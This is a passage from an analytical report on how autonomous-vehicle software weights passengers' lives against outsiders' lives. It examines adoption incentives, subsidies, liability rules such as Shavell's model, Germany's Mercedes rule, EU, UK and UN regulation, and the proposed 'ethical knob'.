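A high k could even reduce adoption. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that damaged public confidence and ended the companies' driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Public anger would probably have been worse if either company had explained that its software was designed to put passengers first.

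Companies therefore have to advertise a high k for it to attract buyers, but advertising it also reveals it to everyone else. Nazari and Noruzoliaee cite a review by Martinho and colleagues of Californian developers' reports, which found that the companies addressed such dilemmas only indirectly and concentrated on safety, cybersecurity and liability. If companies don't disclose k, raising it can harm outsiders without attracting any buyers.

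### Rewarding selfishness with other people's safety

Even if a concession works, it seems to reward people for refusing to treat others as equals. The reward also comes at the expense of other people's safety.

Outsiders may still be better off if AVs favour their passengers. Suppose that if everyone drove, there would be 100 units of harm, half of it to outsiders. If everyone used harm-minimising AVs, passengers and outsiders would each suffer 10 units, while with self-protective AVs passengers would suffer 5 and outsiders 17. If 20% of people used harm-minimising AVs and the rest drove, outsiders would suffer 42 units of harm. If 60% used self-protective AVs and the rest drove, outsiders would suffer 30.2, so a pedestrian who cared only about safety would choose the second arrangement.

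That pedestrian can still complain. If the same 60% of people had accepted harm-minimising cars, outsiders would have suffered only 26. They bear the other 4.2 because car users refused to switch without better treatment. Paying a ransom can also be the best option available, but that doesn't make the demand fair. The comparison with ransom is too harsh on people who are simply frightened of AVs, but it fits someone who knows the AV is safer for everyone and still insists on priority.

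The concession also gives self-protective cars to the 20% who would have accepted harm-minimising ones, so outsiders lose some safety around those cars and gain nothing in return.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* objects more generally to judging AVs by total risk alone, and also considers legal, regulatory and wider ethical issues. One way to address this objection would be to forbid any k that puts pedestrians, cyclists or any other group outside the car in more danger than human drivers do. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars would easily meet this standard.

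The test may be too easy to pass. In the example, it would let AVs cause outsiders almost 50 units of harm when 10 was possible. As AVs improved, manufacturers could keep raising k and give the whole benefit to passengers. A regulator would also need evidence that each increase in k brought in enough new users to leave outsiders safer overall.

### Other ways to attract the same people

A subsidy could attract people to harm-minimising cars without endangering anyone. If it raised adoption to 60%, total harm would be 52, slightly less than the 53.2 with self-protective cars. Adoption would have to reach at least 58.5% to match self-protective cars, which could be expensive, especially since the money would also go to people who would have switched anyway. But taxpayers would share that expense, whereas the harm from a high k falls on whoever is in front of the car.

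A subsidy works best on people who find AVs too expensive. Free trial rides might work better on people who distrust the software. Neither measure would bring robotaxis to a town that has none.

Letting harm-minimising AVs use reserved lanes would cost the government less money and save their passengers time. The benefit would shrink as more people switched, because a lane shared by 60% of cars would be busy too. If the reserved lane were a bus lane, bus passengers would lose time, and cyclists who use it would have more traffic around them.

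Based on the last two columns of the table, a regulator could also offer a higher k temporarily and lower it as AVs became popular. Software makes this technically simple, but it would be politically difficult, because by then 60% of people might own self-protective cars and vote to keep them that way. If buyers expected the change, the offer would attract fewer of them. Lawmakers could at least be honest with buyers by putting an end date in the original law, though a later government could extend it. The problem is smaller with robotaxis, because their passengers pay for one ride at a time and would not have bought a car that later protected them less.

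## Making owners and manufacturers pay for harm to outsiders

Liability law can charge people for the harm their cars do, whereas a subsidy pays them to choose a car that is safer for outsiders. If whoever chooses k has to pay in full for injuries to outsiders, a high k becomes expensive, and the government doesn't have to dictate a setting.

In the earlier example, a car can either swerve, giving its passenger a 10% chance of dying, or stay in its lane, giving an outsider a 50% chance. If a death counts as a loss of 100, the passenger's expected loss from swerving is 10 and the outsider's expected loss from staying is 50. A selfish owner who pays nothing for the outsider's death wants the car to stay in its lane, but one who has to pay for the outsider's full expected loss wants it to swerve.

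If damages cover only a tenth of the loss, staying costs the owner 5, which is less than 10, so the owner again wants the car to stay in its lane. In general, a selfish owner who pays a share *d* of outsiders' losses wants a car with k = 1/*d*, so k is 1 with full damages, 2 with half damages, and unlimited with no damages.

### Three kinds of liability

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product hurts someone, whether the defect is a bad design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning.

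In a negligence case, a court would have to decide how high k can reasonably be. If the court settled on 3, a manufacturer that chose 3 would pay nothing for the resulting deaths and would have no reason to go lower. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays either way, so it has to work out for itself whether a lower k would be cheaper.

Shavell (2019) makes this argument about safety in general in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. Courts don't know enough to say whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. If the manufacturer pays for every crash, it has a reason to work out the answers itself.

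Product liability could even raise k. A manufacturer that expected most claims to come from its own passengers, and few from pedestrians, would save money by protecting the passengers.

### Who pays now

American law on car crashes is based on human fault and compulsory insurance for drivers. UC Davis' *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles* points out that this approach does not easily apply to crashes caused by software errors. Federal guidance on automated driving has no legal force and does not clearly address liability, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Courts therefore decide each claim under general contract or tort law (tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence).

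Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) predicts that claims will shift from drivers to manufacturers and their suppliers. If a human safety operator is on board, a claim may still fall under ordinary negligence.

Companies can also accept liability voluntarily. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* reports that Waymo has accepted liability in advance for how its driving system operates. Tesla contested a case about a crash in a car that a human was supposed to supervise, and lost. A judge denied its post-trial motions in February 2026.

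Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead focuses on insurance, according to Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas's *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*. When an insured AV causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer also pays for injuries to the people in the AV. A broken leg therefore costs the insurer about the same whether the victim was inside or outside the car, so the insurer has a financial reason to prefer a k close to 1.

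A claims director quoted in *Autonomous vehicles are rewriting motor insurance* (Garlick, 2026) expects most of the liability in Britain to end up with the technology provider.

### When two AVs collide

These rules largely settle who compensates the victim, but Shavell finds that strict liability may not make travel safer.

In Shavell's model, every car is an AV and every crash involves two of them. Suppose each side loses 100, for a total loss of 200. The table shows what each side bears.

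| | Own loss | Received | Paid | Total borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Each side compensates the other | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both sides pay the state | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

When the two sides compensate each other, the payments cancel out and each bears 100, as if nobody were liable. Shavell proposes keeping strict liability but having both sides pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Neither side then receives compensation, so each bears its own loss plus the other's.

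The difference affects what people buy. In Shavell's example, converted to these numbers, a safer version of a car costs 4 more and prevents an average of 0.025 collisions a year. It saves 0.025 × 200 = 5, so it is worth having. A buyer who bears 200 per collision will pay the extra 4, but a buyer who bears only 100 won't, because that buyer saves only 2.5.

Liability also affects how much people travel. Suppose that travelling another 1,000 miles a year would cause 0.015 more collisions, at a total cost of 3. Someone who pays half of that, 1.5, will make the extra journeys if they are worth 2 to them, even though the total cost is greater than the benefit.

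The two sides together bear 400 for a crash that costs 200. They are strangers who decide separately, and either one can prevent the whole crash by buying the safer car, so each has to face the whole cost when deciding. The economist William Vickrey made the same point about human drivers in 1968. Shavell agrees that a total of 400 would be excessive if the two sides planned their purchases jointly, because they would then spend too much on safety.

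Making manufacturers pay instead of owners changes less than one might expect. If manufacturers compensate people in the other car, they pass the cost on to their customers, which in Shavell's model happens through a charge per mile. Those customers are compensated for their own losses, so they again bear only 100 per crash. Without any liability, customers would bear their own losses and demand cars that prevent those losses, which would push manufacturers towards safety as strongly as the payouts would. If manufacturers pay the state, their customers bear both the charge and their own losses.

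Shavell's result challenges proposals such as Kyle Logue's for the Cato Institute, which would replace the current mix of American rules for car crashes with a single comprehensive system of liability for carmakers. But the result applies to crashes in which both sides are AVs and lose about the same amount, so it does not show that strict liability is useless when an AV hits a pedestrian.

### Pedestrians and the division of harm

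Shavell's model assumes that each side's loss in a crash is fixed, so it covers how often cars crash but not whom they protect. We can extend it by supposing that a crash is unavoidable and that A's software chooses whether A loses 100 or B loses 50. A car programmed to minimise total harm would let B bear the loss.

If the two sides have to compensate each other, A prefers to take the loss of 100, because B then has to pay for it. Full compensation makes A indifferent to A's own losses, so k is 0, which is too low. If both sides pay the state instead, as Shavell's rule requires, A compares 100 with 50 and chooses correctly, so k is 1 in this example. Without liability, k is too high. This reasoning applies better to damage to cars than to deaths, because no payment makes people indifferent to dying.

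Under ordinary strict liability with full damages, the owner of an AV that hits a pedestrian bears any loss inside the car and pays for the pedestrian's injuries. The pedestrian usually owes nothing in return, so the payments don't cancel out, and the rule therefore already leads to k = 1. Shavell likewise thinks strict liability may work tolerably well where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, as long as careless victims can lose their compensation.

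The most obvious objection to Shavell's proposal is that victims get nothing, because damages go to the state. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves, and that insurance compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. That is reasonable for car owners, but a cyclist would have to buy insurance against danger from other people's cars. A law could instead make AV owners pay pedestrians and cyclists directly, and pay the state only for losses in other AVs.

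People who had to pay the state would also want to hide their crashes. In the example, the two sides would save 200 between them by not reporting the crash. Shavell thinks this problem might be difficult to overcome for other kinds of accident, and is unsure whether the scheme would suit them. The problem is easier to solve for AVs, because they record their movements and the state could require the systems that store these records to report every crash.

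Persuading the public that the rule is fair would be harder. Owners are liable whenever their car is involved in a crash, so the owner of an AV waiting at a red light would have to pay for the injuries of a driver who hit it from behind.

### How buyers and other drivers respond

Liability also affects how many people buy AVs. *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) models a government, one AV manufacturer, and buyers who choose between an AV and a car they drive themselves. The government sets the share of damage from AV-caused crashes that the manufacturer must pay, and AV owners are responsible for the rest. The manufacturer then chooses how safe to make the AV and what to charge for it.

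When manufacturers bear a larger share of the liability, they make AVs safer but also charge more for them. Owners are liable for less, but their savings don't make up for the higher price, because many had too little insurance or money to pay their whole share anyway. Fewer people therefore buy AVs, and the others keep driving conventional cars.

In the simulations, the best share of liability for the manufacturer depended on how much it cost to make AVs safer. If safety was cheap, the manufacturer made a very safe car anyway, so liability mainly put buyers off, and the best share was zero. If safety was expensive, the best share was 100%. When Dawid and colleagues varied five of the model's assumptions, their main findings held in all but one of 60 checks. But they did not estimate the cost of safety from real companies, so a government can't use the model to tell which case it is in.

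Feess and Muehlheusser's argument for favouring passengers involves a similar trade-off, and Muehlheusser worked on both models. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also suggests easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future AVs. However, in Dawid and colleagues' model, every crash does the same damage and the cars never choose whom to protect. A manufacturer free of liability would have less reason to avoid raising k to please its customers.

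Liability can also make other drivers less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) simulates a lawmaker who sets standards of care, a manufacturer that chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers who choose how careful to be. After a crash, each side's share of the loss depends on how its care compares with the standard.

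Human drivers took less care around AVs than around one another because they relied on the AVs to avoid crashes. As AVs grew from about 10% to 80% of traffic, their sensors improved and human drivers became more careless around them, though total crashes still fell. But when the standard was five times as strict for AVs as for people, human drivers were always careless around AVs.

In these simulations, the lawmaker did best by adjusting the standards as AVs spread. Once AVs made up more than half of traffic, this led to slightly more crashes than equal standards did, because the lawmaker was minimising the combined cost of crashes and precautions rather than the number of crashes. The model assumes that drivers can tell which cars are AVs, and nobody has tested its predictions on real roads. It still gives a reason to reduce payments to people who caused their own injuries. Such reductions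 would matter most if outsiders could count on full compensation.

In *Safety, liability, and insurance markets in the age of automated driving*, Vignon and Bahrami (2024) look at who sells the insurance. In their model, a carmaker provides the automation and another company provides roadside equipment that helps the cars drive. Travellers can buy cover from either company or from a conventional insurer.

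A monopoly that provides both the cars and the equipment covers travellers fully and considers the whole cost of accidents when it decides how safe to be. If two companies decide separately, travellers may still have full cover, but the carmaker considers only part of that cost. A suitable liability rule can correct this. Conventional insurance gives everyone full cover but can make travel less safe, so carmakers may still have too little reason to prevent crashes in a country where every victim is paid.

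### Where a price is not enough

Shavell assumes that damages equal the harm, but damages may be much lower than the harm when someone dies. Anderson and Auffhammer valued a life at $5.8 million. If courts awarded $1 million per death, a selfish owner would want a k of 5.8, which is high enough for the car in the opening example to stay in its lane and endanger the outsider.

Low awards would also be unequal. Courts often base damages for a death partly on lost income, so a company trying to minimise its payouts would have a reason to protect high earners ahead of children and pensioners.

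Insurance weakens the incentive further if everyone pays the same premium. An owner who raises k gets all the extra protection but shares the extra cost with every other customer. Shavell expects premiums to reflect each car's mileage and risk per mile, which would solve this if insurers could measure the risk well enough. They can already see large differences between fleets. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers. The effect of one setting would be much harder to see in claims data, but an insurer that could read k directly could charge more for a higher k.

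Some owners and manufacturers can't pay for the harm they cause. An owner with $50,000 and no insurance can lose only $50,000, whether the car breaks someone's leg or kills four people. Similarly, a start-up bankrupted by one fatal crash has no more money to lose in a second. Compulsory insurance helps only if it covers enough. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that Members of the European Parliament recommended a compulsory insurance scheme in 2016, along with a fund to make sure that victims got full compensation. Such a fund protects victims, but it doesn't charge the person who chose a high k.

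It may also be impossible to prove that a setting caused a particular death. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles. If a higher k had raised that risk by a fifth, there would have been one or two more, and nobody could have identified them. A victim claiming the software was defective might need the car's records and a simulation of what the car would have done with a lower k.

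Strict liability largely avoids this problem, because a company that pays for every crash also pays for the extra ones, even if nobody can identify them. But the company pays only when someone can connect its car to the injury. A cyclist who rides into a ditch because an AV passed too close may be unable to show which car it was.

Finally, some buyers will pay whatever protection costs. In the invented country where Johanna lives, a protective car spares her a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, and every million such cars kill an average of three outsiders a year. At the standard figure of $5.8 million per death, she would owe about $17 a year in expected damages. If she values her own life at the same figure, the protection is worth only $5.80 a year to her, so she has no reason to buy the car.

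But many parents would pay $17 a year to protect a child. If everyone did, 30 people would die each year instead of 10, and the payments would total $174 million. To prevent those 20 extra deaths, the country would need a limit on k as well as a price.

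## German law and the rule against sacrificing uninvolved people

German law limits k in a clause nicknamed the "Mercedes rule". The name comes from a 2016 interview with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz.

### An interview in Paris

Von Hugo spoke to the magazine *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show. According to Motor Authority, the magazine reported on 7 October that the company's future AVs would put their own occupants first. Fortune (2016) wrote that the cars would do this even at the cost of pedestrians' lives. The cycling website road.cc wrote that cyclists were also likely victims and expected cycling groups to object.

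Von Hugo's quoted words were less clear-cut. The advice was to "save the one in the car" if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death. A harm-minimising car would sometimes do the same. For example, a car might be able either to save its passenger and certainly kill a pedestrian, or to kill its passenger and still have a 50% chance of killing the pedestrian. The first option results in one death and the second in 1.5 on average, so even a car with k = 1 would protect its passenger. But von Hugo was not quoted as saying that a car should save the pedestrian when the pedestrian is the one it can be sure of saving, so readers had some reason to take the advice as a promise to customers.

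Mercedes quickly backed away, saying that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. The magazine told Jalopnik that it had not heard of any mistake. Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law would not let it favour one person over another. Germany had no statute on AVs at the time, so Daimler presumably meant the general law on killing.

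According to Jalopnik, Mercedes had no good answer to give. It would have lost buyers by putting pedestrians first, and putting passengers first sounds monstrous, especially from a luxury brand whose customers are richer than the people they might hit. Daimler instead promised the highest possible safety for all road users, which is compatible with almost any k.

### Twenty rules

Germany's transport minister had already appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to consider such questions. It first met on 30 September 2016, a week before the magazine's report. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The members included philosophers, lawyers and a Catholic bishop, as well as senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 recommended rules, which had no legal force.

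Under these rules, protecting people comes first, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents an injury. In an unavoidable crash, it must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It must not "offset" victims against one another by treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. General programming to reduce the number of people injured may still be justifiable. Those who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

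The ban on offsetting seems to contradict the permission to reduce the number injured. The ban follows a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state would treat innocent people on a hijacked aircraft as mere instruments if it sacrificed them to save others. The commission thought software could be different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If a program reduces every road user's risk equally, it also serves the people who later die, at least until the crash. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

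This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting, but the condition is stricter. Their mandate could leave someone who goes everywhere by car worse off, so it wouldn't reduce everyone's risk, let alone reduce it equally. Hardly any rule for dividing risk would meet this condition, because people spend different amounts of time inside and outside cars.

The commission then retreated from its own argument and denied that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it thought that saving as many people as possible might be right when several were already in immediate danger. Its members could not agree on this and called for more research.

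Another rule, which applies more directly to everyday driving, is that AVs should drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This gives a car behind a cyclist a good reason to wait when a lorry is approaching.

### One passenger against one pedestrian, or against five

The table shows how the commission's rules apply when an AV can save either its only passenger or the pedestrians, but not both. It also takes into account a principle from the commission's explanatory text that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

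| Rule or principle | One passenger or one pedestrian | One passenger or five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| People before property | No answer, since both are people | No answer |
| No weighing by personal features | No answer, unless being a passenger is such a feature | The same |
| No offsetting of victims | No answer | Counting lives can't justify killing the passenger |
| Reducing the number injured may be justifiable | No answer if both would certainly die | Save the five |
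| Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | Save the pedestrian, if uninvolved | Save the five, if uninvolved |
| No duty to sacrifice oneself | The passenger need not die | The passenger need not die |

The last two rows conflict even with one life on each side, unless they only restrict where a car may steer. In that case, the car may not steer towards a bystander to save its passenger, but it doesn't have to steer its passenger towards danger to save someone already in its path.

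In the example from the start of the report, staying in lane gives an outsider a 50% chance of dying, and swerving gives the passenger a 10% chance. On this reading the car may stay in its lane, as it would with any k above 5. Now suppose a lorry is heading for the car. Staying in lane gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying, and swerving onto the pavement gives a bystander a 10% chance. Here the car must stay in its lane, which it would do under a weighting only if k were below 0.2.

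No single k describes this car. In both cases it accepts five times as much risk as a harm-minimising car would. Many people nevertheless think it matters whether a car hits somebody in its path or turns towards somebody who was safe. The distinction is harder to apply to a planner that chooses a new path many times a second, because even staying in lane means steering on a bend.

The commission discussed a similar case without resolving it. An AV on a hillside road detects children playing ahead, and the only way to avoid them is to go over a cliff. A human driver could choose to die for the children, but in an AV a programmer would have made that choice for the person inside, which the commission thought endangered people's moral self-determination. Even if nobody can program genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question, as the commission concluded, the car still needs instructions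 for handling them.

### Who accepted the risk

The usual argument for protecting uninvolved people is that passengers accepted the risk of travelling by car. A passenger chose the journey, benefits from it and brought a heavy, fast machine onto the road, while someone sitting outside a café did none of this. If one of them has to face the danger, it seems fairer that the passenger should.

The argument is strongest for the person at the café. The occupants of an oncoming car accepted the same kind of risk as the passenger, and a cyclist is also travelling for their own purposes. A pedestrian who crosses a road knows that traffic is dangerous. If accepting a risk only means knowing about it and going ahead, almost everyone on the road has accepted the risk of traffic.

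Some passengers have accepted very little risk. A small child doesn't choose to be strapped into the back seat, and a disabled person may have no other way to reach a hospital. Even an adult who accepts the risk of an ordinary crash hasn't necessarily agreed that the car may be programmed to sacrifice them.

A company could deal with part of this objection by telling passengers how the car divides risk. An adult who knows that a car has k = 1, and has a reasonable alternative, accepts that setting by getting in. But the company can't get consent this way from the pedestrians whom a car with k = 10 will pass. Their lack of consent is a better reason to limit k than the claim that passengers have already agreed to everything that might happen to them.

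The danger each person creates also matters. A two-tonne car can easily kill a cyclist, but a cyclist can hardly hurt the people inside it. The cyclist therefore has a strong claim to protection despite choosing to use the road. The commission's wording fits this idea better than the idea of consent, because it refers to people who help generate the risks. But it does not define "non-involved", and a cyclist also generates some risk, mostly to pedestrians.

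Neither argument gives an exact value for k. If passengers had to accept any risk, however large, to spare a bystander the slightest one, k would be 0, and the car could hardly drive past a pavement with people on it. The arguments make it hard to defend a k above 1. They also give some support to a k below 1, as did Bracanović's point that the passenger gets the ride and the pedestrian may get nothing.

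### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only some of the commission's rules. The act covers AVs that operate without a driver in areas the authorities have approved. Every such vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life ahead of other interests. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not choose between them based on personal characteristics.

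Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the rule about uninvolved people, but it did not require cars to save the larger number either. If a car had to choose between one passenger and five pedestrians, one manufacturer could argue that "reducing harm" means saving the five. Another could make its cars brake in their lane regardless of who was in front, and argue that the Act does not require cars to sacrifice anyone. Parliament therefore left a question on which the commission could not agree to carmakers, who have a commercial interest in pleasing their customers.

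Lawmakers had reason for caution because most German legal scholars take the constitution's guarantee of human dignity to forbid offsetting one life against another. But the hijacked aircraft is a poor model for most crashes, because a car's planning software can seldom predict who will die on each path. It compares chances of harm, and choosing the path with the smaller chance is different from deliberately killing an identified person.

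The government added the Mercedes rule in a decree of June 2022, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces. Under the rule, when a car can avert a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, protecting those people must not rank below protecting the occupants.

This restricts k to at most 1 in such emergencies. A car with k = 2 would give a passenger's risk double weight, which seems to rank outsiders lower. The decree's wording makes no exception for partial priority, though a manufacturer might argue that it forbids only absolute priority for passengers.

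The decree protects more people than the commission's rule did, because it covers other road users as well as uninvolved third parties, so a cyclist doesn't have to count as uninvolved to be protected. But the protection is weaker, because the decree guarantees these people a rank no lower than the passengers' instead of forbidding their sacrifice. The clause doesn't rule out a k below 1, although the decree also gives the safety of occupants, other road users and third parties the highest priority. The government probably intended equality.

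Treating people equally still does not settle whether a car should save one passenger or five pedestrians. A harm-minimising car adds up the five pedestrians' risks and saves them. If German constitutional law forbids adding up risks this way, neither side has priority. The car could then choose at random or always brake in its lane, but always saving the passenger would rank the pedestrians lower.

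A car that always brakes in its lane seems to satisfy the decree. The decree requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so by braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone, including its own occupants. So it does not expressly require the car to hit a wall to spare a pedestrian. The manufacturer would have trouble defending a car that swerved onto the pavement to protect its passenger but stayed in its lane when a pedestrian was in danger.

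The clause also covers only danger to life, so it does not clearly apply to a choice between breaking one person's leg and breaking another's, and it may not apply to the small risks of ordinary overtaking. A car might obey it in every emergency and still pass cyclists slightly too closely every day. The decree's general duty to drive safely would have to prevent that.

### Who has to obey

The German limit mainly binds the designer. A manufacturer can't sell an AV without an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which chooses test scenarios from a catalogue the manufacturer supplies. Tests could expose a car that always saves its passengers, but they would be unlikely to distinguish a car with k = 1 from one with k = 1.2, so the authority would probably need to examine how the software scores risk.

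Owners must also make sure that someone checks the vehicle every day before it operates and inspects it fully every 90 days. If they later activate automated driving functions without approval, they commit an offence punishable by a fine. Passengers have no comparable duties, but they can't lawfully be offered a setting that ranks outsiders' lives below their own. The Mercedes rule alone would not stop a manufacturer from offering a setting that let passengers take on more of the risk.

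The rule was still in force in late 2026. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) amended the decree, but only its section on permits for test vehicles.

So far the rule has applied to few cars. Germany had no significant number of driverless vehicles by May 2026, according to the parliamentary research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). Mercedes-Benz and BMW had sold cars that could drive themselves in some conditions but needed a driver ready to take over. The rule did not cover these cars, because it applies only to vehicles that don't rely on a driver. In early 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping the self-driving systems because of high costs and low demand.

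### Whether being a passenger is a personal characteristic

The 2022 decree also helps to interpret the 2021 Act, which on its own left it unclear whether a car could favour its passengers. The Act bans weighing people by personal characteristics, but being a passenger is a temporary role. The ethics commission's examples of such characteristics were age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, and a program that protected whoever was in the car would use none of these.

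One could read the ban more broadly, based on its purpose. If it exists because every life has equal value, a car with k = 10 violates that purpose as clearly as one that prefers the young. Passenger priority can also disadvantage particular groups indirectly, because people who can't afford a car are outsiders more often. Jalopnik's remark about luxury cars reflects the same worry. But on this reading, almost any traffic rule could count as weighing personal characteristics, since age and income affect how people travel.

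The narrower reading is more convincing. If the Act had already banned passenger priority, the government would not have needed a separate clause a year later. This isn't conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes repeat a rule to make it clearer. But the European Union also put the two bans in separate clauses, which suggests its drafters saw them as different.

A ban on discriminating by personal characteristics is not enough to limit k, because a designer can still favour passengers unless the law also mentions the distinction between people inside and outside the car. German criminal law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save their own life, but a programmer is not in such danger when writing the code.

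### The European Union, Britain and the United Nations

In 2022 the European Commission set rules for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the EU. They ban weighing people by personal characteristics, and they ban giving the protection of human life inside the vehicle priority over the protection of life outside it. On the natural reading, the second ban also limits k to 1. The rules require the car's strategy for avoiding crashes to take account of road users' vulnerability. A planner that scores the severity of injuries already does this, because the same impact does more harm to a cyclist than to someone in a lorry.

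The EU limit binds manufacturers that apply for approval, and passengers have no right to a different setting. The rules do not settle whether a car should save five people instead of one, so anyone writing software to follow European ethical recommendations still has to decide how to add up risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 and is in force.

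As of May 2026, EU approval was still limited to small series. According to the Commission's explanation, reproduced by Europalov, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year, and the Commission considered it appropriate to start lifting this limit with cars that park themselves. A car looking for a parking space at low speed will rarely have to choose between two deaths, so the rule on dividing risk will matter more once the EU allows mass production of self-driving cars for ordinary roads.

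Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, does not directly limit k. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. A self-protective car could meet both aims because it can cause far less harm than human drivers do, even if it endangers outsiders more than a harm-minimising car would.

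The comparison with a careful driver may still limit k indirectly. A careful driver leaves a cyclist enough room even when that means passing uncomfortably close to an oncoming lorry, so a regulator could refuse to authorise a car that didn't. Ministers could also use the principles to say how AVs should divide risk. The Act makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Someone in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

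The newest rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum on vehicle standards approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The forum also considered a parallel technical regulation for countries that use a different approval system. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States endorsed the new rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, they were expected to take effect about a month later.

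These rules also bind designers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the duties in the proposed technical regulation. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the software in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document the case that it can drive safely. They must also monitor and report on the vehicles in use. The list includes no limit on k and no duties for passengers. The monitoring could still help a country that sets its own limit, if manufacturers have to report who was hurt in each crash and whether they were inside the car.

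## The proposal for a dial that lets passengers set their own priority

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explored a control that would let passengers decide beforehand whom the car should protect if it could no longer avoid a crash. The car would then carry out that decision. Passengers could choose to rank the lives of people outside the car below their own, a setting that German manufacturers are not allowed to offer.

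The usual problems with fixed programs are that people may refuse harm-minimising cars and that manufacturers, if left to choose, will favour their customers. The three researchers want to avoid these problems, but the most original part of their paper is the legal argument that a court might excuse a passenger for a choice it would not excuse in a programmer.

### Three positions

The first version of the knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, so k is 0. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally (k = 1) and saves the larger number. If the numbers are equal, it follows a default or chooses at random. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers, so k has no limit.

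The dial's setting matters only when a passenger is in danger. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and its passengers are safe either way, it hits the passer-by at every setting.

Altruistic mode can do as much harm as egoistic mode. A car in altruistic mode would kill a family of four on board to save one pedestrian, just as a car in egoistic mode would kill four pedestrians to save one passenger. Either way, three more people die than in impartial mode.

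The person who turns the knob also decides for everyone else in the car, including children. Contissa and colleagues think people might change the setting when a child is on board. They also suggest egoistic mode could protect the passenger's family. If that included relatives outside the car, the software would have to pick them out from other pedestrians, which is harder to defend than protecting whoever is in the car.

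### A driver, a programmer and a passenger

Necessity is a legal defence for people who commit what would normally be a crime to escape a danger. The details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm, which they did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid. Their response must also be proportionate to that danger.

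Suppose a car will kill a pedestrian unless it swerves and kills the person inside. A human driver who did not create the danger and stays on course can plead necessity, because staying on course is the only way to survive. Contissa and colleagues think this holds even if several pedestrians die.

A programmer who writes the same response into the software is in no danger. Some legal systems may accept a necessity defense from someone who acts to save another person, but this is controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argues that the law does not generally allow people to kill an innocent person to save others. Where courts take that view, the programmer has no clearly lawful option, because writing either program means choosing arbitrarily between two lives. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system could justify a program that would kill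 several pedestrians to save one passenger.

Programmers also lack a defence that is available to drivers whose own lives are not at stake. A driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians, instead of swerving into one passer-by, can say that it is worse to kill someone than to let people die. A programmer chooses the car's response in advance, so staying on course is as deliberate as swerving. The same is true of a passenger who sets a knob, so Contissa and colleagues want the car to minimise deaths whenever its passengers are safe.

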